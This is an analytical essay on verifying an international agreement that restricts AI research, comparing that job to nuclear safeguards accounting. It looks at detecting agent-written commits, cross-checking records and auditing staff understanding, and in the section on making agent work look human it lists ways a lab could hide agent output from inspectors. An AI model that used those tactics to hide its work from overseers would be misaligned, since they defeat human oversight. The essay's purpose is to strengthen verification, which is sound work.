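The problem is worse at larger plants. Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, cites a 1990 calculation for Japan's Rokkasho plant, designed to reprocess 800 tonnes of fuel a year. With annual stocktaking, an uncertainty of 1% and a 5% false-alarm rate, inspectors would have had a 95% chance of noticing a theft only if it reached 246 kg, enough for about 30 weapons. Lyman, then at the Union of Concerned Scientists, was arguing for stricter accounting. Besides accounting, the IAEA uses seals, cameras and unannounced inspections.

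The same problem of scale affects commits, because uncertainty about the number of agent commits grows with the lab while the amount of code that matters does not. If a lab makes 25,000 commits a month and the inspector's estimate of the agent share is uncertain by 20 percentage points, the estimate could miss 5,000 agent commits, and an important training method may need only one.

The wrong false-alarm rate is what the IAEA calls a systematic error, one that stays the same over a series of measurements. Repeating a measurement averages out random error but not systematic error. Inspectors estimate systematic error by measuring samples whose contents they already know. At a lab, commits from a supervised workplace would serve as these known samples.

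#### Sudden and slow losses

The IAEA distinguishes abrupt diversion, in which someone takes a significant quantity at once, from protracted diversion, in which they take it in small amounts over the period between stocktakings. If a plant measures its stock every month with a random error of 6 kg, a loss of 24 kg in March is four times the error and easy to detect. A loss of 2 kg a month is only a third of the error each time. Over twelve months the losses add up to 24 kg, but the random errors also accumulate, to about 21 kg, so the total is still not statistically significant. Any systematic error would add to the uncertainty every month.

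Statisticians have studied this problem since at least the early 1980s. *Timely Detection of Materials Loss* (Markin and Shipley, 1982) compared several tests, including Page's test, a form of CUSUM, by how soon they detected a loss and how likely they were to catch a sudden one. *Incorporation of Page's Test in the Separation and Safeguards Performance Model* (Cipiti, McDaniel and Burr, 2014) describes Page's test as well accepted and effective against both sudden and gradual losses. Burr and Hamada (2014) applied a joint CUSUM test to sequences of MUF (material unaccounted for) values. These tests use the available data better than separate monthly checks do, but a slow enough loss can still stay within the measurement error. Similarly, agents that took over a lab's work gradually would be harder to notice than agents that took it over all at once.

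#### What happened when material went missing

A large MUF often has an innocent cause, and nuclear inspectors do not treat it as proof of diversion. At a plutonium fuel plant in Tokaimura, Japan, the MUF had reached about 69 kg by 1994. The operator believed most of it was powder stuck inside the equipment, but its instruments could measure that powder only to within about 15%, or 10 kg, so the IAEA could not rule out that someone had taken enough for a weapon. The IAEA wanted the operator to cut open the equipment and recover the powder. According to Lyman, the operator refused until an advocacy group publicised the dispute. The operator then spent $100 million removing and replacing equipment, and by November 1996 had reduced the MUF to less than 10 kg.

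Accounting can also reveal problems that other systems miss. At the Thorp plant in Britain, a broken pipe leaked a solution containing about 190 kg of plutonium, and nobody noticed for eight months. Several safety indicators were not working. The plant's accounting staff found the first sign in March 2005, when the amounts shipped and received didn't match. It took another month to confirm the leak.

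In both cases, the numbers showed that something was wrong, and someone then had to look inside the plant to find out what. The Tokaimura dispute also shows why an AI agreement should specify what a lab must do about an unexplained anomaly, and by when.

The comparison is seriously limited because plutonium stocks, additions and removals have to balance, and no similar rule limits the number of commits. The nearest substitute is the amount of code a declared staff could plausibly write, which is an estimate of human behaviour. Computing capacity is a closer match to plutonium, since each chip can run for only 24 hours a day. Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting", in which a data centre records what its chips did and shows that too few chip-hours are left over for a violation.

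### From agent activity to a breach

Even a perfect estimate of the agent share would leave most of the legal question open. An inspector may need to establish up to three separate claims:

1. Agents were active in the lab's repositories.
2. The agents did AI research, and not other work.
3. The agreement restricted that research.

Suppose Mara Lindqvist, the invented engineer, has an agent commit three changes at night. One corrects the layout of a billing page, another runs a permitted safety test on an old model, and the last adds a new training algorithm. All three could be 40 lines long with equally detailed messages, and a detector would give them similar scores. All three support the first claim, but only the safety test and the training algorithm support the second, and only the training algorithm supports the third.

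Commit statistics bear mainly on the first claim. They help somewhat with the second if the inspector calculates them separately for each repository, since a rise in agent activity is more relevant in the training code than in the billing system. They barely help with the third, which depends on what the code does and where the agreement draws the line. Scher's paper deliberately leaves that open.

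The rule determines how many of the claims matter. If it forbids AI systems from doing any AI research, the first two are enough. But the draft treaty restricts research no matter who does it, so a lab could break it with code its staff wrote by hand, and the lab's commit statistics would look normal.

Uncertainty compounds when a verdict depends on several claims. Suppose that after an anomaly an inspector thinks there is an 80% chance that agents were active, a 40% chance that they did AI research if they were active, and a 25% chance that any such research was restricted. On these invented figures, there is a 32% chance that agents did AI research and an 8% chance that they did restricted research. Even strong evidence that agents were active can therefore leave a breach unlikely.

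### What an anomaly should lead to

An anomaly in commit statistics is enough to start an inquiry. Writing about lie detectors, Scher argues that even weak or unreliable signals can be useful for prompting further investigation. The same applies to commit statistics, as long as a false alarm doesn't burden the lab much.

False alarms would be common. If inspectors tested 20 labs every month with a false-alarm probability of 1%, the small value that the IAEA suggests, they would expect two or three false alarms a year. At 5%, they would expect twelve. Lyman argued that nuclear inspectors should accept more false alarms to improve the chance of catching diversion. With commit statistics, extra false alarms are much easier to accept if the first response is only a request for an explanation than if an alarm could halt a lab's work.

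The IAEA's procedure has several stages that an AI agreement could copy. Inspectors first try to resolve a discrepancy in the records. If it involves a significant difference in the amount of material, the agency classes it as a possible anomaly. If the country's explanations and the routine inspections are still inadequate, the agency can carry out a special inspection, which may give it access to more information or places than usual.

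The inspector would first ask the lab for an explanation and supporting records. The lab might have hired contractors, adopted a new template for commit messages or imported an old project. Scher suggests checking such records against visible results, like product releases. This step should resolve most false alarms. For example, if the flagged fraction rose in the week the lab adopted the template, and rose equally for everyone, the inspector would have little reason to continue.

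If the explanation didn't fit, the inspector could interview the people whose commits had changed most. Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention already have the right to interview staff at the facilities they visit, and Scher and Thiergart expect interviews to help check many kinds of claims about AI. Lindqvist could explain what she was working on, why she committed forty changes in one night and which tools she used. The statistics would help the inspector choose whom to interview and which weeks to ask about.

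AI-assisted code review could then address the second and third claims directly. If the lab's code already went through automated screening, the anomaly would be a reason to look more closely at particular repositories and dates. If not, the anomaly could justify a one-off review. The inspector could also check whether the logs of models running on monitored chips accounted for the suspected agent work. If they didn't, the code might have come from undeclared chips, which would be more serious than the original anomaly.

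Harack, Trager and colleagues point out in *Verification for International AI Governance* that every verification tool is imperfect and that inspectors often need to combine several. Combining tools works best when they fail for different reasons. A rush to finish a product could raise output, night-time commits and the number of large changes together, so those three signs may be little stronger as evidence than one. The rush would be much less likely to make an interview or a model's usage log misleading.

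## How easily could a lab make agent work look human?

The estimates of agent share so far have assumed that a lab records its work in the ordinary way. A lab that was breaking a ban would have a reason to alter whatever an inspector measured, so a statistical signature is better evidence the more it would cost the lab to suppress. Nobody seems to have measured these costs, but general reasoning puts the signatures in a rough order:

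| Signature | What the lab would have to change | What it would lose |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of commits and gaps between them | When it records finished work | Some hours of delay |
| Length of commit messages | How agents describe their work | Some useful explanation |
| Size of each change | How it divides up the work | Time spent dividing and rechecking |
| Total output | How much work it records | Much of the benefit of using agents |

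### From the cheapest signature to the dearest

Commit timing is the easiest signal to hide because a lab can delay recording the work its agents finish. Suppose agents finish 160 changes at a steady rate between 6 pm and 10 am, and the lab adds them to the repository at a steady rate over the next eight hours. The average change waits 12 hours, but the lab still gains 160 changes a day. The wait matters only when a colleague or another agent needs a change sooner. The gaps between commits would also reflect when the lab recorded the work, so the agents' original bursts would disappear.

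The delay stays short only while the lab can record changes as fast as agents finish them. If agents finish 400 changes a day and the staff could plausibly have made only 300, the backlog grows by 100 a day and reaches 3,000 after 30 days. Holding back a growing pile of work hurts the lab far more than a short delay.

Changing the commit messages would take slightly more effort. Detectors rely mostly on message length, which is a matter of style, and Horikawa and colleagues warn that a change in a tool's default style could make earlier detectors obsolete. Ghaleb argues that blending in is harder than removing labels, because an agent's descriptions become less useful when their style changes. That loss is real but probably small, since human teams manage with about ten words per message.

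A lab can make each change look ordinary by splitting up larger ones, but this leaves other evidence. Splitting a 60-line change into three of 20 lines triples the number of commits without changing the total number of lines. Someone or something also has to check that the software still works after each smaller change.

Holding down total output is the biggest sacrifice because the lab loses part of what it wanted the agents for. Anthropic reports eight times as many merged lines per engineer as in 2024. A lab in that position would have to give up three quarters of the code to keep its recorded output to twice the old level.

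The signals that work best on single commits are therefore among the easiest to remove, and when a signal is easy to remove, a normal result is weak evidence of compliance. For example, if 95% of honest labs and 90% of cheating labs would show normal working hours, an inspector who was 50% confident that a lab was honest would be only 51% confident after seeing normal hours. Strange hours would instead lower that confidence from 50% to 33%, so they would still be worth looking for.

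### No published test of disguise

No published study appears to have tested commit-based detection against deliberate disguise. Horikawa and colleagues removed agent labels from commits whose authors had not tried to pass them off as human. In January 2026, Ghaleb warned that people might imitate human patterns to avoid detection and that detectors would need continual updates. *AgenTag*, published in August, concedes that a determined adversary could lower its accuracy and leaves measuring the drop to future work.

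The closest evidence comes from Horikawa and colleagues, who compared agent and human commits with similar message lengths and sizes. XGBoost did barely better than guessing on Claude Code and somewhat better on Copilot. Those agent commits happened to resemble human ones. A lab that disguised its commits on purpose might also remove the habits that still distinguished Copilot's, or it might introduce new oddities that a detector could learn. Until someone tests this, an inspector should treat the published figures as an upper limit on accuracy against a lab that is trying to hide its agent work.

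### Signals that vanish without intent

Ordinary ways of working already hide much of the evidence. Supervised agents tend to commit during office hours, as many ordinary bots do, and squash merging erases the gaps between commits. Some agents, such as Aider, have no account of their own. Aider commits under the developer's name with a suffix added, and *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* found 25,215 such commits from 355 developers by searching for the suffix. Without it, the author field would match that of the developer's own commits.

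A change in workflow can also weaken a detector, as the changes in Copilot's merge messages probably did. Horikawa and colleagues expect detection to get even harder if the messages people write keep getting closer in length to those agents write.

An inspector who finds no signature can't tell whether the lab avoided agents or used them in a common way that leaves none. Squash merging isn't a sign of concealment either, because many honest teams do it. The inspector would have a better reason to ask questions if the lab changed how it merges code in the same month that a ban took effect.

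### Would throttling be a partial success?

Throttling means limiting or delaying agent output so that its rate or timing looks human. Delay alone costs a lab little, but limits on volume might achieve some of what a restriction is for, even if the inspector never catches the lab. The argument has four premises:

1. To avoid suspicion, the lab has to keep its total recorded output below the headcount ceiling.
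2. The staff's own work takes up part of that allowance.
3. Agents can add only the remainder to the record.
4. The code that agents add to the record is a fair measure of how much they add to the lab's research.

It would follow that the ceiling limits how much hidden agents can speed up research.

Suppose a lab declares 300 staff, who could plausibly produce up to twice the usual amount of code. At the rate used earlier, 21.2 pull requests per developer per month, they would normally produce 6,360 a month, so hidden agents could add at most another 6,360 before the recorded total became implausible. If the staff stopped writing code, agents could produce all 12,720, but the lab's recorded total would still be no more than double the usual amount.

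The first three premises are little more than arithmetic if the headcount is accurate and the inspector enforces the ceiling. But the size of the allowance depends heavily on the margin. A ceiling of three times the usual output would leave room for the code of two more labs. The allowance also renews every month, so a lab that used all of it for two years would gain the equivalent of two years' work from a second lab. No single month would need to look unusual, as with a slow diversion of plutonium.

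Whether this counts as success depends on what it is compared with. Scher and colleagues want to postpone superintelligence, potentially for decades, and a lab that secretly works at twice its old rate threatens that aim less than one that openly works at eight times its old rate. But their treaty would stop the most dangerous research altogether, so the proper comparison for that research is no output at all, and an extra lab's worth of output would be a serious failure. Throttling looks more like a partial success under a speed limit, which allows some progress.

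#### Better code instead of more code

The fourth premise is the weakest, because agents might write many versions of a change and the lab might record only the best. The quality of its work would then improve while the volume stayed normal. Developers already discard a lot of what agents write. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) analysed almost 18,000 coding-agent sessions that open-source developers had agreed to log. It found that 59% of the agents' code survived into commits and that developers deleted about 30%.

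Choosing the best of many versions has diminishing returns if their quality follows a normal distribution. The best of 10 is about 1.5 standard deviations above the average and the best of 100 is about 2.5, so ten times as much hidden work gains only one more standard deviation. The quality of research ideas may not follow a normal distribution, though. If a few ideas are thousands of times more valuable than the rest, a wider search could remain worthwhile for much longer.

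The company that doubled its output in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* showed little sign of such a gain in quality. It reversed about the same share of its changes as before, and the available measures of follow-up fixes showed no clear change. This is weak evidence about a lab under a ceiling, because the company had told its engineers to produce more pull requests, while such a lab would have every reason to make each one more valuable. These measures would also not detect a better design or a more useful experiment.

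#### Discoveries that take a few lines

A more serious problem is that a valuable research result can be tiny. Scher notes that algorithmic secrets are often small pieces of knowledge, and one published training method took only 34 lines to add to an existing framework. A lab with an allowance of thousands of pull requests a month could always record a change that small. Even if the ceiling had no margin, the staff could make room by recording slightly less of something else.

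Finding the right 34 lines may take hundreds of failed experiments, which use computing capacity but need not appear in the repository. Scher cites industry practitioners who say that many ideas work in small experiments and then fail at larger scale, so a lab would usually want to test a promising method on more chips. If those chips were monitored, inspectors could review the training code for new methods. That review would reduce the value of a hidden discovery, but the limit on commits would have contributed almost nothing to the review.

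#### Work that never becomes a commit

Agents also do a lot besides write code. In 25% of the sessions that Baumann and colleagues studied, people wrote all the committed code and used the agent for tasks such as understanding code, debugging or managing the repository. Across all sessions, the most common specific request was for help understanding existing code, at 18% of prompts, compared with 12% for creating new code. These developers were early adopters working in public, so the proportions at a private lab could be quite different.

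An agent could make Mara Lindqvist, the invented engineer, a much better researcher without writing any of the code she commits. It could read papers, analyse results and suggest the next experiment, while she typed every change herself. This would probably break an agreement that banned agents from AI research, but might be legal under one that restricted only the code they wrote.

AI spending can reveal some of this activity. At the company that doubled its output, spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026, while pull requests per developer rose only about 1.7-fold. Part of the increase in spending came from developers switching from another tool, whose cost is not included in these figures. Even so, a ceiling on pull requests would have missed most of the growth in the company's use of agents.

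Given these objections, the argument is strongest for large engineering jobs where the lab needs the code itself, such as rebuilding a data pipeline. By Kwa's simple formula, if coding takes up half of researchers' time, limiting a lab to twice its old volume of code instead of eight times would cut its research output from about 2.8 times the old level to 1.4. But the formula counts only the benefit from more code, so the limited lab's output could be well above 1.4 times the old level if agents also found better ideas or chose better experiments.

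### Do the commits match the people?

A lab could also be caught if its commits didn't match other records of what its staff were doing. If Lindqvist's name is on forty substantial changes in March, other records should show that she was employed then, spent time at work, discussed at least some of the changes and answered questions about them. Scher's list of possible records includes meeting notes, computing workloads, and the building-entry and network logs that some companies already use to catch employees with a secret second job.

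| Record | What should agree with the commits | Innocent reasons for a mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| Payroll and contractors' invoices | The named authors worked for the lab at the time | The lab merged a former employee's work late |
| Building-entry and network logs | Authors were at work or online around the recorded times | Someone worked offline or on a remote machine |
| Discussion and meeting notes | People planned or debated the important changes | They talked in person, or the change was minor |
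| Code reviews | Reviewers raised questions and authors answered them | The team often approves changes without comment |
| AI bills and model logs | AI use fell when the lab said it had stopped using agents | The lab still uses AI for permitted work |

Altering one record can create a conflict with another. If a lab spreads an agent's overnight commits across Lindqvist's working day, some may fall during a flight or a day off. An inspector who has only commits and payroll can compare one pair of records, but an inspector who has commits and all five kinds of record in the table can compare 15 pairs. Different people usually keep these records, so falsifying more of them would require more people to cooperate, and any of them could report it.

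Records held outside the lab are harder to change. A bank has records of salaries, and an outside cloud provider has records of the computing it sold. The signed code ledger that Scher describes could also make tampering harder if inspectors received each entry as the lab made it. The lab could still delay recording a change, but it could not rewrite last month's commits after learning which logs the inspector wanted to see.

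Even an honest lab's records won't match perfectly. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* linked developers' accounts to logs of their AI use and, where possible, to their job roles. Even with the company's cooperation, it found roles for only about 91% of the current employees it tried to match. An inspector would have to know how often such gaps occur at a compliant lab before treating one as suspicious.

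#### When reviews no longer show attention

AI has made code reviews less reliable as evidence of human work, because a review is supposed to record one person's attention to another's code. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) surveyed 2,590 developers and found that 82% had used AI for reviewing. Between 13% and 23%, depending on the use, had let it generate comments autonomously. A lab could therefore produce a convincing discussion of a change that no person had read. It could fake meeting notes and chat messages the same way, but falsifying payroll and entry logs would take more than generating fluent text.

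Companies that use agents openly also have thin review records. At the company that doubled its output, the share of pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. About half received a human approval with no comment, both before and after. An inspector who treated silent approval as a sign of hidden agents would wrongly suspect this company of concealing agent use, even though it had told everyone to use them.

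Bodkin and colleagues found a similar decline in public repositories belonging to 224 organisations, most of them AI developers. Between early 2024 and June 2026, the number of human review comments per thousand changed lines fell to 36% of its earlier level for pull requests with signs of AI use and to 46% for the others. Over about the same period, the median regular contributor's code output rose by 183%. These results would be consistent with reviewers writing roughly as many comments as before on nearly three times as much code, although the figures do not cover exactly the same pull requests.

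Staff at frontier labs may give code even less attention. Bodkin and colleagues quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who admits he "barely" looks at raw code anymore. For a lab like that, the change in comments per line after a ban would be more informative than the level before it. If people went back to writing the code, there should be less of it to review, and comments per line would probably rise. If the rate stayed low, that would be a reason to look more closely, but staff might also have lost the habit of commenting.

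A lab that had people genuinely review the agents' work would not need to forge anything. At 20 minutes each, reviewing the 6,360 extra pull requests in the earlier example would take 2,120 hours a month, or the full working time of about 13 people. A lab of 300 would notice losing that much staff time but could spare it. Understanding the changes well enough to defend them would take much longer.

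#### Asking people to explain their work

Bodkin and colleagues propose testing that understanding directly. In their comprehension audits, independent auditors choose a piece of research and ask the staff responsible to explain its design, code and results. The staff get little notice and may not use AI to answer. Together, they must be able to explain how the software works and why they made the main decisions, but not why a neural network behaves as it does.

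The number of audits required depends on how common the problem is. If a fraction *f* of the lab's projects would fail and auditors pick *n* at random, the chance of finding at least one failure is

$$1-(1-f)^n$$

If a quarter of projects would fail an audit, auditing 17 at random gives a 99% chance of finding at least one that fails. If 5% would fail, it takes 90 audits. Starting with the most suspicious projects, based on mismatches between commits and other records, should reduce these numbers.

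A failed audit would show that staff did not understand work in their own names, and an agent might be the reason. It would not establish who wrote the code, since people also forget old projects or inherit them from colleagues. Lindqvist could also pass by studying code that an agent had written. That would serve human oversight, which Bodkin and colleagues designed the audits to maintain, but the audit would have missed a violation of a ban on agents.

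Even a complete set of matching records covers only work that enters the lab's normal systems. Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that secret projects can escape this kind of audit, but they think large-scale AI research needs so much computing capacity that it would be hard to hide inside a lab. Small experiments would be easier to hide because they may need only a few chips.
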